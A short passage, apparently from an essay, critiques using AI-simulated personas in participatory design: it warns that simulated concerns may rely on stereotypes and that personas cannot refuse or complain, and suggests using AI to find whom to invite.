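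The brainstorming tool can also fill in what an imagined person privately thinks, in ten words or fewer. Its instructions for risks call for ways the person's background might make them "specifically vulnerable or targeted". For an elderly migrant, the model will probably describe someone confused and easily cheated, even though many elderly migrants are neither. The studies did not measure how often such stereotypes occurred. Organisers could find out by asking ten people from the group in question to mark each simulated concern as right, wrong or irrelevant, and to add what is missing.

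A perfectly accurate simulation of job-seekers might improve a hiring tool, but it would give real ones no say in it. It would also be easier for the employer, because a persona can't turn down the invitation, ask what happened to its recommendation or complain to a regulator.

AI is safer to use before the workshop, when organisers are deciding whom to invite. If a model's list of people affected by a hospital's new system also includes cleaners, night staff and visiting relatives, the organisers can recruit some of them.
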